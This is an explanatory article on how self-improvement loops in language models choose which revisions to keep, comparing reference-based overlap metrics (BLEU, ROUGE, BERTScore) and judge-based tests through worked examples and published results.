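# Choosing acceptance metrics for self-improvement loops in language models

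## How a self-improvement loop decides which revisions to keep

In a self-improvement loop, a language model revises its own outputs and an automatic acceptance test determines which revisions to keep. The kept text may go to a user as a final answer, or it may become training data so that the next version of the model produces similar answers on its first attempt. Developers use these loops because human annotation is slow and expensive, and a model can write far more candidate text than any team could read. Nobody reads most of what the loop keeps, so the acceptance test has to replace human review. The test consists of a score and a condition on that score, for example that a revision must score higher than the draft it replaces.

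### One round of the loop

*Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2025) describes a loop called STaPLe (Self-Taught Principle Learning), which teaches models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to correct their own open-ended answers. The loop needs a dataset of prompts, each paired with a reference (also called the gold response), which is an answer that the developers take as good.

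The model first drafts an answer to a prompt. The loop measures how similar the draft is to the reference, and if the two are close enough it keeps the draft and moves on. The score above which this happens is the entry threshold. Below it, the model sees the reference as a hint and writes several "principles", short statements of what a better answer would do. It then criticises the draft and writes one revision per principle, this time without the reference in view, since it could otherwise copy it. (A principle could still carry the wording of the reference across. Ramji and colleagues admit as much and rely on the prompt to discourage it.)

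Now the loop scores every revision against the reference and picks the closest. Write $f$ for the similarity measure, $y^1$ for the draft, $y^2$ for the best revision and $y^G$ for the reference. The loop accepts the revision only if

$$f(y^2, y^G) > f(y^1, y^G).$$

The improvement margin is the amount by which a revision has to win, and here it is zero. If no revision wins, the loop discards the whole example. After a pass through the dataset, the developers fine-tune the model (continue its training) on the accepted examples, and the new model starts the next round. The rounds can continue until the answers stop getting closer to the references.

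Other loops use the accepted text differently. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of language feedback by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), separates feedback that acts while a model is answering from feedback that acts in training. Feedback during answering changes only that answer, whereas feedback in training changes the model's weights and so all its later answers. A revision accepted by mistake in training can therefore make many answers worse rather than one. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies an intermediate case, in which a model rewrites the instruction it works from. In each generation the model proposes four rewrites, and the best one replaces the current instruction if it scores higher on a small set of questions. The weights never change, but the accepted instruction affects every answer that follows.

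### Four jobs for one score

A self-improvement loop can use its score to decide whether a draft needs revising, rank the candidate revisions, and check whether the best one beats the draft. Developers can also use the score to decide when to stop. STaPLe uses similarity to the reference for all four purposes.

Using one score for all these decisions is convenient, but good performance on one is weak evidence of good performance on another. Ranking requires only that the score put the candidates for one prompt in the right order. An entry threshold also requires a given value to mean the same thing on easy and hard prompts. A score that runs low on every answer to a difficult question may order those answers perfectly and still send good drafts back for revision. Comparing the best revision with the draft again requires only the right order, but when scores are noisy, the top-scoring revision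 has often won partly by luck. Stopping depends on an average over many prompts, which must mean the same thing from round to round even as training adapts the model to the score.

### Tests with a reference and tests without one

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the oldest of the well-known loops, kept a model's reasoning whenever the final answer matched the known correct one. It prompted GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, with a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning before each answer. The loop then fine-tuned the model on the reasoning it had kept, and repeated. When the model answered incorrectly, the loop showed it the correct answer, asked for reasoning that led there, and trained on the result as if there had been no hint. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the method reached 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a model about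 thirty times larger that was trained to predict the answers directly. *EpiCaR* (2026) still uses STaR as its main iterative baseline, but notes that such training often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

Mathematical answers can be checked by exact match because they are usually numbers or short expressions. Code can be checked with unit tests. These checks cover only the final result, not how the model reached it. A CommonsenseQA question has five options, so a blind guess passes one time in five, and whatever reasoning came with the guess goes into the training set.

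Open-ended text can't be run like code, and matching it against a reference answer is unreliable because two excellent summaries of the same article may share hardly a sentence. Tests run by outside tools give a model reliable feedback, as Tayal and colleagues point out, but only in domains with an independent way to establish the right answer. In other domains, a loop needs a substitute that scores revisions on a scale.

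One alternative to exact matching is to score how similar an answer is to the reference. The score may count shared words and word sequences, as the older measures BLEU and ROUGE do, or it may compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Ramji and colleagues treat exact matching as a special case of similarity, and their method works with any similarity measure. These reference-based tests need a good answer for every prompt, and they penalise equally good answers that differ from the reference.

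A reference-free test scores an output without comparing it to a reference answer, usually with a judge model, which is a language model prompted to grade an output or choose between two. In an early example, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model drafts an output, comments on it and rewrites it, with no training. The loop stops after at most four rounds, or earlier if the comments are favourable or a numerical score passes a threshold, and returns the version with the highest score. Across seven tasks, the refined outputs did better than single-pass outputs in human preference and on automatic measures, with an average improvement of about 20 percentage points.

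In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model being trained judge its own answers. The model, built on Llama 2 70B, wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each on a five-point scale for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The loop averaged three grades for each answer because they varied between readings. It then paired the highest- and lowest-graded answers, rejecting the pair only if their grades were equal, and used direct preference optimisation to train the model to favour the higher-graded answer. The grades served only to rank the new answers against each other, and the loop did not compare them with an earlier draft.

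A loop can also score an answer without a written grade, by using the log probability that the model itself assigns to it, $\log \pi_t(y \mid x)$. Theoretical work such as *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses loops of this kind. The score takes almost no extra compute and needs no reference answer, but it measures how likely the answer already is under the model, rather than whether it is correct. This weakness extends to self-grading generally. Tayal and colleagues report that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer, and that internal feedback cannot fix errors caused by missing knowledge.

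### The proxy score and held-out quality

Whatever the test, the loop selects revisions using a proxy score, which is a stand-in for quality. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write $u(x,y)$ for the true usefulness of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ and $\hat{u}(x,y)$ for a model's estimate of it. The loop has access only to $\hat{u}$. To learn about $u$, developers need held-out quality, meaning quality as measured by people, checks or test items that played no part in selection.

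In Hu and Tang's experiments, the loop chooses instructions by their accuracy on one set of questions, and held-out accuracy is measured on 600 others that are used for neither selection nor feedback. The inflation of the chosen instruction is its accuracy on the first set minus its held-out accuracy. This subtraction makes sense because both figures are accuracies on the same task. A judge's score of 4.2 out of 5 and a human preference rate of 60% are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

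A held-out measurement may also not be fully independent. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 compare their model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and their model's win rate rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then 20.44% over successive versions. GPT-4 had not chosen the training pairs, so the rise does not just reflect the model's grading of its own answers. But GPT-4 is a judge model too, and if it shares a preference with the model that chose the pairs, answers that fit that preference will win more often. The gains were also uneven, with no improvement in mathematics and logical reasoning.

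### Why filtering acts like reinforcement learning

A loop that filters outputs and then fine-tunes on them may look like ordinary training on good examples. Mathematically it is close to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries outputs, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards those with higher rewards. Zelikman and colleagues showed the connection for STaR. Let the reward be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the expected reward, the direction in which to change the weights, is then an average over sampled outputs of

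$$\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot \nabla \log p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}).$$

The first factor is zero for every failed output, which leaves the usual fine-tuning gradient on the outputs that passed. STaR only approximates this, because it decodes greedily and takes several training steps on each batch.

A sharper version comes from Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*. Let $A$ be the set of answers that the test accepts. If the loop samples until it has enough accepted answers and trains on those, the expected update is

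$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \,\middle|\, y \in A\right] = \nabla \log \Pr(y \in A \mid x),$$

so the training climbs the log probability of passing. Davis and Recht write the set as the correct answers, but nothing in the algebra uses correctness. Any set that a test can mark out will do, including the set of answers that a bad test prefers. The logarithm also gives extra weight to prompts on which the model seldom passes, since its slope is one over the pass rate. A prompt on which the model never passes contributes nothing.

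The identity assumes fresh samples from the current model. For a fixed, filtered dataset, Qin and Springenberg (2025) make the weaker claim, in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, that fine-tuning maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) derives the bound from the inequality $u \geq 1 + \log u$, where $u$ is the new model's probability for an output divided by the old model's. The two sides are equal when $u = 1$, so the bound loosens as the new model moves away from the one that generated the data.

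STaR and several of its successors train only on accepted outputs. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) attributes their stability to the lack of negative examples, which gives the objective an upper limit. Yuan and colleagues use preference pairs, which also include rejected answers as examples for the model to move away from.

The effect compounds over many rounds. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a model that retrains repeatedly on outputs picked according to a reward $r$. If each pick is made from many candidates and the model fits the picked data perfectly, each round multiplies the probability of an output by $e^{r}$ and rescales. Suppose one kind of answer makes up 10% of a model's output and scores one point higher than the rest. Its odds grow by a factor of about 2.7 per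 round, so its share rises from 10% to 23%, 45%, 69%, 86% and, after five rounds, 94%. This growth depends only on the reward, so it happens whether or not that kind of answer is better. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the expected reward climbs to its maximum while its variance shrinks to zero. In their experiments, which used toy data and small images rather than text, retraining amplified the biases of the reward. With a flawed score, this leads to over-optimisation, where the proxy score keeps rising after held-out quality has stalled.

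### When a round can improve the model

For a round to help, the answers that pass the test must be better on average than the answers the model already produces. With answers that are simply good or bad, the requirement is easy to state exactly. Let a share $p$ of the model's answers be good, and let the test pass good answers with probability $a$ and bad ones with probability $b$. Among the answers that pass, the good share is

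$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b},$$

which exceeds $p$ only if $a > b$. With $p = 0.6$, $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.4$, filtering raises the good share from 60% to 75%. The same test applied to a model that is already right 90% of the time raises it to about 95%, so the benefit shrinks as the model improves even if the test gets no worse.

Song and colleagues describe the general case using the generation-verification gap, which is the average true quality of the outputs after filtering or reweighting minus the average before. The gap is positive if the weights correlate positively with true quality on every prompt. The candidates must also differ in quality for selection to help, and the fine-tuned model must closely reproduce the filtered distribution to keep the gain. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a matching definition for a test that picks one answer out of several, under which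 the gap is positive if the test picks a correct answer more often than the model produces one.

Researchers usually expect a positive gap because judging is often easier than writing. In *Language Model Self-Improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had three sizes of FLAN-T5 write sentences around given words and then judge whether sentences met the requirement. The models wrote acceptable sentences 27%, 39% and 60% of the time and judged correctly 42%, 54% and 66% of the time. These figures do not establish that $a > b$. If the judged sentences were the models' own, a judge that always answered "no" would have been right about 73% of the time with the smallest model. Pang and colleagues call the comparison preliminary. Their stronger result is that training on self-evaluations raised accuracy on hard reasoning tasks from 31.23% to 37.09%, although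 Song and colleagues caution that fine-tuning can raise a benchmark score merely by teaching the expected format.

Song and colleagues measured the generation-verification gap directly on two mathematics benchmarks. For the smallest models, it was zero or negative under nearly every method of self-verification, even though those models solved some of the problems. Where the gap was positive, it fell to about zero within a few rounds, regardless of model size, and the effective diversity of the answers also fell.

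## Scoring a revision by its similarity to a reference

A loop that scores revisions against a reference assumes that similarity to the reference indicates quality, but it doesn't need the model to recognise its own good work. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) stated this assumption for machine translation in *BLEU*: the closer a translation is to a professional human one, the better it is. They wanted an inexpensive way to compare translation systems, and they averaged their score over hundreds of sentences. Gehrmann (2025) recounts in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that researchers later used similar scores as training rewards for translation, captioning and summarisation. An acceptance test applies such a score to one answer at a time, so scoring errors no longer average out.

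### Counting shared words

BLEU measures precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive words) that also occur in the reference. Simple counting would give a perfect score to nonsense. Against the reference "The cat is on the mat", a candidate consisting of "the" seven times has a precision of 7/7. Papineni and colleagues therefore clip each count at the number of times the n-gram occurs in the reference. Since "the" occurs twice there, the precision drops to 2/7. In general,

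$$p_n = \frac{\sum_g \min\big(\text{count of } g \text{ in candidate},\ \text{count of } g \text{ in reference}\big)}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in candidate}},$$

where the sum runs over the distinct n-grams $g$ in the candidate. Precision alone favours very short candidates, because the two words "of the" match perfectly any reference that contains them. BLEU corrects for this with a brevity penalty, which depends on the candidate's length $c$ and the reference's length $r$:

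$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1, e^{1-r/c}\right) \cdot \left(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4\right)^{1/4}.$$

For summaries, Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, turned the question round and measured recall. ROUGE-N is the number of matching n-grams divided by the number in the reference, so it shows how much of the reference the candidate covers. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has $L$ words, the reference $m$ and the candidate $n$, then recall is $L/m$, precision is $L/n$, and their harmonic mean is

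$$F_1 = \frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

Lin's formula also allows other weightings. In the summarisation competitions for which he built ROUGE, the weighting made the score depend only on recall. That setting would work badly in a loop, since a revision could then add any amount of text without lowering its score.

### A worked example

In this example, the reference is "Take the tablet with food twice a day", which has eight words. The model's draft is "Take the tablet twice a day". All six of its words occur in the reference in the same order, so its ROUGE-L is $12/14 = 0.857$. One revision is "Take the tablet without food twice a day". Seven of its eight words match, so it scores $14/16 = 0.875$. Another revision is "Have one tablet at breakfast and one at dinner". Only one of its nine words, "tablet", matches, so it scores $2/17 = 0.118$.

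The loop accepts a revision only if it scores higher than the draft. It therefore accepts the first revision, which tells the patient to do the opposite of what the reference advises, and rejects the second, which gives the same advice as the reference in different words. The other overlap scores lead to the same decisions.

| Score | Draft | "...without food..." | "...at breakfast..." |
|---|---|---|---|
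| BLEU, n-grams up to 4 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| BLEU, n-grams up to 2 | 0.641 | 0.791 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1 (recall) | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| ROUGE-2 (recall) | 0.571 | 0.714 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L ($F_1$) | 0.857 | 0.875 | 0.118 |

The draft in the first row scores zero because BLEU uses a geometric mean. The draft shares no run of four words with the reference, so $p_4 = 0$ and the whole product is zero. Papineni and colleagues expected this to be extremely rare over a test set of reasonable size, but it happens often in single sentences. A loop that scores short answers needs a smoothed version of BLEU, which avoids these zeros.

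These formulas give every word the same weight. Replacing "with" by "without" loses one match, as would replacing "tablet" by "pill", and the revision more than recovers that loss by adding "food". Taking word order into account only partly guards against reversed facts. In one of Lin's examples, the reference is "police killed the gunman", and the candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". ROUGE-2 gives both the same score because each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L separates them, at 0.75 and 0.5, but 0.5 is high for a sentence that reverses who killed whom.

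The arithmetic also explains how length affects the result. Suppose a revision adds $j$ words to a draft and $k$ of them lengthen the common subsequence. Its ROUGE-L rises exactly when

$$\frac{k}{j} > \frac{F}{2},$$

where $F$ is the draft's score. In the tablet example one of the two added words matches, and 0.5 exceeds 0.43. For a draft that scores 0.2, anything over one matching word in ten is enough, and common words such as "the" and "of" may supply that in almost any added sentence. Padding therefore pays best when the draft is poor. Deletion works the other way: cutting a sentence that shares nothing with the reference raises the score even if the sentence was true and useful.

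### Matching embeddings instead of words

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) addresses the penalty on paraphrase. In its example, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second has the right meaning. ROUGE-L also ranks them in the wrong order, scoring the first 0.44 and the second 0.25.

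BERTScore gives credit for similar words as well as identical ones. A language model such as BERT first converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector that depends on the surrounding text. The method then compares every token of the reference with every token of the candidate by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. For each reference token it takes the most similar candidate token, and the average of these best matches is the recall. Precision comes from the same procedure applied to the candidate's tokens. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between token $i$ of the reference and token $j$ of the candidate, and the two texts have $m$ and $n$ tokens, then

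$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j} s_{ij}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{i} s_{ij}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The matching is greedy, so several tokens can match the same token in the other text, and word order affects the score only by changing the vectors. An optional weighting gives rare words more influence than common ones. The calculation is fast enough for a loop. Zhang and colleagues scored 2,998 translated sentences in 15.6 seconds on a single graphics card, compared with 5.4 seconds for BLEU.

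Zhang and colleagues tested whether BERTScore notices small changes that reverse a meaning, using sentence pairs made by swapping words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured how well each metric ranked true paraphrases above false ones by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a true paraphrase outscores a false one. Random ranking gets 0.5. BLEU got 0.527 and ROUGE-L 0.536, so they were nearly useless on this test. BERTScore got 0.685, which supports Zhang and colleagues' claim that it is more robust than the other metrics, but it still ranked the false paraphrase first about three times in ten.

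Negation poses a similar problem. In the tablet example, the word "without" contributes only one of the eight similarities averaged, and its best match in the reference may well be "with", which is used in much the same contexts. In *Excision Score*, Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues (2025) list negation, sarcasm, rare words and technical jargon among the things that embedding-based measures handle poorly. A loop that switches from ROUGE-L to BERTScore should reject fewer good paraphrases, but it may still accept the dangerous revision.

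### Narrow ranges and long answers

Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but BERTScore values occupy a small part of that range. *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark for story continuation, compared 32 system configurations. On a scale from 0 to 10, BERTScore ranged from 8.02 to 9.08, while the average rating from three judge models ranged from 3.30 to 9.39. Zhang and colleagues had noticed this compression and suggested a linear correction. They compute the average score $b$ of randomly paired sentences, which have almost nothing in common, and replace each score $s$ with $(s-b)/(1-b)$. If $b$ were 0.80, scores of 0.85 and 0.90 would become 0.25 and 0.50.

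The correction keeps the order of the candidates, so it changes nothing for a loop that keeps any revision scoring higher than the draft. It matters when the test uses a threshold or margin, because an improvement of 0.02 on the raw scale becomes 0.10 on the corrected one. The correction also doesn't make the score stricter about errors. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) tested how well automatic scores measure whether a rewritten legal sentence keeps its meaning. BERTScore had the second-highest correlation with human ratings, but it gave a higher rating than people did in 82% of cases. A score like that may rank revisions tolerably and still let bad drafts pass an entry threshold.

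Some training methods remove the similarity score's original scale. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, reward a model partly by the BERTScore between its line of dialogue and a reference line. They subtract the average score of a group of sampled answers and divide by the group's standard deviation, which puts BERTScore on the same scale as their other rewards. But when the answers in a group barely differ in score, the division enlarges differences that may be noise.

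Such small score differences are common when answers are long. A fluent answer on the right topic contains many words with close counterparts in the reference, and one wrong claim hardly changes an average over several hundred tokens. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) found that ROUGE-L and BERTScore gave similar scores to clearly better and clearly worse long answers, so they trained a scorer on human ratings instead.

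Similarity scores are also harder to use when the draft, the revision and the reference share text. Gruzinov and colleagues consider a document with a long passage to keep and a short one to change. As the long passage grows, the revision's BLEU score approaches 1, however wrong the change is. They cite a benchmark for updating facts in articles, on which returning the old article unchanged scored 77.4 on ROUGE. A loop that requires a revision to score higher than the draft would reject an unchanged copy, but the shared text still shrinks the difference in score between a good edit and a bad one.

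Their remedy is to align the three texts, remove what they all share and compare only the rest. On a code-repair benchmark, this raised the correlation with passing the tests by more than 21% relative to BLEU and similar measures. The approach best suits edits, where the reference is itself a revision of the same original. It would not fix the tablet example either, because removing the shared words leaves "with food" in the reference, "without food" in the revision and nothing in the draft, so the revision still has one more match than the draft.

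### What the choice of reference does to the score

Most prompts have many good answers, but a dataset usually supplies one. *BLEU* reports that a human translator scored only 0.257 out of 1 against two references. The same translations scored 0.347 against four, because four references offer more acceptable phrasings to match.

*References Matter* (2025) examined three summarisation datasets with several human-written summaries of each text. When the researchers scored each human summary against the others, ROUGE-L averaged between 25 and 29 out of 100, although all of the summaries were supposed to be models of good work. A seemingly lenient entry threshold of 0.4 on ROUGE-L, or 40 out of 100, would therefore send the average human summary back for revision. On one dataset of news articles, the best- and worst-scoring human summaries of the same article differed by about 35 points on ROUGE-1,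 compared with under 20 points for the outputs of different summarisation systems. Replacing one good reference with another can therefore change a score more than replacing the system.

The choice of references can also change how systems rank. The researchers ranked the systems with different randomly drawn sets of references. With one reference per text, the rankings by BLEU and ROUGE agreed only weakly to moderately between draws, and some pairs of rankings were negatively correlated. A loop with a single reference uses one such draw for each prompt, with no way to tell what another draw would have favoured. BERTScore rankings were more stable on the news articles but showed little or no agreement between draws on a second dataset covering twelve genres.

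A flawed reference does more harm than an unusual one. Similarity is highest when the candidate copies the reference, so no answer can score higher than the reference. Suppose the dataset wrongly gave "Take the tablet without food twice a day" as the right answer. A correct draft, with "with" in place of "without", would score 0.875. A revision that introduced the mistake would score 1, and the loop would accept it and train on it.

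A reference with no errors can still be worse than the draft. In *References Matter*, three graduate students rated summaries without knowing who or what had written them, and they typically rated the language models' summaries above the human references. Claude 3.5 averaged 4.75 out of 5 for coherence and 4.26 for relevance, compared with 4.54 and 4.22 for the human summaries. GPT-4o scored below the human summaries on both. When the draft is already better than the reference, a revision that brings it closer to the reference can make it worse. This will happen more often with newer models unless the references also improve.

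### Agreement with human judgement

Published correlations between these scores and human ratings vary so much that a single figure would mislead. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, found that many studies report no correlation or inconsistent ones, and that the studies differ in their tasks, statistics and quality of human ratings. The correlation also depends heavily on whether a study compares whole systems or single answers.

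Papineni and colleagues compared BLEU with human ratings of Chinese-to-English translations by three machine systems and two people. Zhang and colleagues used far larger collections, including translations into English from seven languages, and also tested twelve image-captioning systems. In *BenGER* (2026), reviewers graded 45 solutions to problems in German law, 30 by people and 15 by language models, without knowing their origin. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) gives typical figures from earlier research on summaries.

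| Task | What people rated | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, Chinese to English | 5 systems | BLEU 0.96–0.99 | Papineni and colleagues |
| Translation into English | single sentences | BLEU 0.15–0.42, BERTScore 0.26–0.55 (Kendall) | Zhang and colleagues |
| Image captions | 12 systems | BLEU −0.02, ROUGE-L 0.09, BERTScore 0.32 | Zhang and colleagues |
| German legal problems | 45 solutions (15 for BERTScore) | BLEU 0.70, ROUGE 0.68, BERTScore 0.59 | *BenGER* |
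| Summaries | varies by study | word overlap about 0.4 | *LLM as a Meta-Judge* |

The first row is the least relevant to a self-improvement loop because it is based on five systems of very unequal quality, with scores averaged over many sentences. Papineni and colleagues warn that BLEU scores for individual sentences will often differ from human judgement, and they attribute the method's success to averaging.

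The second row comes closest to what an acceptance test does. Kendall correlation measures how often two rankings put a pair of items in the same order. Ignoring ties, a correlation of $\tau$ means the rankings agree on a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of pairs. Depending on the language, that share is 63% to 78% for BERTScore and 57% to 71% for BLEU. Random guessing would give 50%. So even in translation, where the source sentence leaves a writer fairly little freedom, either score would often rank the worse of two candidates higher.

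Training on many examples reduces the effect of random scoring errors, which favour no particular kind of answer, but not the effect of systematic ones, such as a preference for the reference's wording. Repeated rounds of selection amplify systematic errors.

In captioning, BERTScore's recall had a correlation of 0.89 with human preference, its precision −0.11, and the combined score 0.32. This may be because people penalised captions more for leaving things out than for adding words. Zhang and colleagues recommend the combined score for translation, but anyone building a loop for another task would have to check that choice against human ratings.

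BLEU and ROUGE did surprisingly well on the legal solutions. *BenGER* found correlations of about 0.7 for both human-written and model-written solutions. The correlation of 0.59 for BERTScore covers only the 15 model-written solutions, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.85. It is therefore no evidence that BERTScore is worse than BLEU at this task.

Similarity scores appear to agree less with human ratings of summaries as the summaries improve. *References Matter* found that scores for individual summaries had weak or no correlation with human ratings on both datasets it tested, and that correlations were lower for the outputs of language models than for those of older systems. The two sets of outputs came from different datasets, so part of the drop may have other causes, but earlier research had also found that agreement falls as outputs get better. When most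 candidates are competent, a score has to detect small differences in quality, which variation in wording easily hides.

### When overlap is informative

Word overlap works best when good answers can't differ much. Legal problems are probably an example, since a solution has to name the right provisions and apply them in a conventional order, so two good solutions share many of the words that matter. Length limits have a similar effect. One dataset in *References Matter* contains summaries of at most 75 characters, and on it the rankings of systems stayed much the same whichever references the researchers used, with average correlations above 0.7 for every measure. The researchers suspect that the summaries' brevity made the rankings stable. Stable rankings show that the score depends little on the choice of reference, which a reliable test requires, but they don't prove that people would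 agree with the rankings.

Using several references helps because a candidate needs to resemble only one of them. Lin takes the highest ROUGE score over all the references, and Zhang and colleagues do the same with BERTScore. In the tablet example, adding "Have one tablet at breakfast and one at dinner" as a second reference would give the rejected revision a perfect score. But the "without food" revision would still score higher than the draft, so extra references reduce wrongful rejections more reliably than wrongful acceptances.

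References also have to be numerous and varied. On the news summaries, ROUGE needed between five and ten references to become as stable as BERTScore was with one. More references brought the scores closer to human ratings for the older systems, but made no difference or slightly reduced agreement for the language models. Papineni and colleagues found that using one reference per text preserved their ranking of five systems. They concluded that one could be enough with a large test set, provided that the references did not all come from the same translator. Their reasoning depends on averaging over many texts, which is not possible when accepting or rejecting a single revision in a loop.

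## What happens when a model is trained on word overlap

Training on many examples evens out the random errors of a word-overlap score but not its systematic ones. Only experiments can show how much harm these do, and two studies from 2025 seem to disagree. In one, models trained on BLEU did almost as well as models trained on a reward model, a network that uses past human preferences to predict how much people will like an answer. In the other, training on ROUGE-L or BERTScore lowered GPT-4's ratings of the models' answers.

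### Earlier attempts in translation and summarisation

The idea is much older than either study. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of a reference one word at a time and never optimises BLEU itself. BLEU also has no useful gradient, because it counts matches. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways translation researchers got round this. Minimum risk training weights the error of each candidate translation by its probability under the model, then shifts the probabilities to lower the total. Policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE use BLEU as the reward in reinforcement learning. The MIXER algorithm optimised BLEU with a mixture of objectives.

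Summarisation researchers similarly used ROUGE as a reward, often with disappointing results. Training was unstable because gradients estimated from samples vary a lot from one step to the next, and several studies reported that text quality fell. Overlap can rise while readability falls because the simpler scores barely depend on word order. In the tablet example, "day a twice food with tablet the take" has a perfect ROUGE-1 score.

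Chang and colleagues attribute their better results to stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms.

### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

Before training anything, they measured how often BLEU gives the higher score to the answer that people prefer. Their data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. After they removed ties and very short or long texts, 889 prompts remained. Chatbot Arena has no reference answers, so they had several language models write them.

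With five references per prompt, choosing the answer with the higher BLEU score matched users' preferences 74.2% of the time. Two reward models, with 8 and 27 billion parameters, matched them 76.7% and 77.6% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger one). Always choosing the longer answer would have matched them 65.1% of the time. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so BLEU's 9-point lead over the length rule is clear, but its smaller gap to the reward models is less certain.

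This looks better than BLEU's results on single translated sentences, where it ordered 57% to 71% of pairs correctly. But agreement would probably be lower in a self-improvement loop, where a draft and its revision usually come from the same model and share much of their text. The Chatbot Arena answers came from different models, and the users had a clear preference in every pair.

Agreement also depended on which model wrote the reference. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, agreement was over 72%. With one from a model with half a billion parameters, it was 60.9%, which is worse than the length rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a far stronger model, but its references gave only 69.5%. They were 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared, and Chang and colleagues suspect that the many unmatched n-grams obscured the difference between the two answers. BLEU did poorly in mathematics,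 probably because equivalent expressions can share few symbols.

For training, Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, from Tulu 3, a public instruction dataset. Each prompt came with one reference, and people had written 45% of these and language models the rest. The starting model answered every prompt, and the researchers kept the 5,000 prompts on which its answers had the lowest BLEU scores.

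They trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, here eight. An answer with reward $r_i$ then receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. GRPO has no draft to beat, so it is not an acceptance test. It does resemble the step in which a loop ranks its candidates.

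The experiments started with the base versions of two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Llama first needed fine-tuning on the 50,000 examples to handle chat prompts. GPT-4.1 mini judged the models' responses on four benchmarks of open-ended requests (MT-Bench, two versions of ArenaHard, and WildBench). The table shows the average score across the four benchmarks, out of 100.

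| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not run |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model (8 billion parameters) | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the references, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the references, as many steps as with BLEU | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
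| Developers' own instruction-tuned version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Training on BLEU produced about nine-tenths of the reward model's gain on the larger Qwen model and six-tenths on the smaller one. On Llama it did slightly better than the reward model. BLEU was also up to 48 times faster to compute. The random reward is an important control because earlier work had found that even random rewards could improve Qwen models at mathematics. Here they did almost nothing for one model and harmed the other, so the BLEU scores must have carried information.

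With the same number of training steps, plain fine-tuning on the references did better than the BLEU reward on both Qwen models and about as well on Llama. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between the two methods is strictly fair. Still, much of the benefit may have come from having good references, which a model can learn from without any overlap score.

Two of the co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen model, which they had not seen before, without knowing which reward had produced which answer. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer as good or better in 67.5% of pairs, the other in 52.5%. In the remaining pairs, they preferred the answer from the model trained with the reward model. Where both raters had a clear preference, they agreed only somewhat more often than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa was 0.34). The ratings are consistent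 with the two methods being roughly equal, but they don't show that BLEU was better.

The BLEU-trained model did slightly better on an automatic check of whether web searches support its factual claims. It scored 89.0 and 54.2 on two sets of questions that call for long answers, compared with 87.0 and 50.5 for the model trained with the reward model. The two were level on a third set. The check does not measure whether the claims answer the question.

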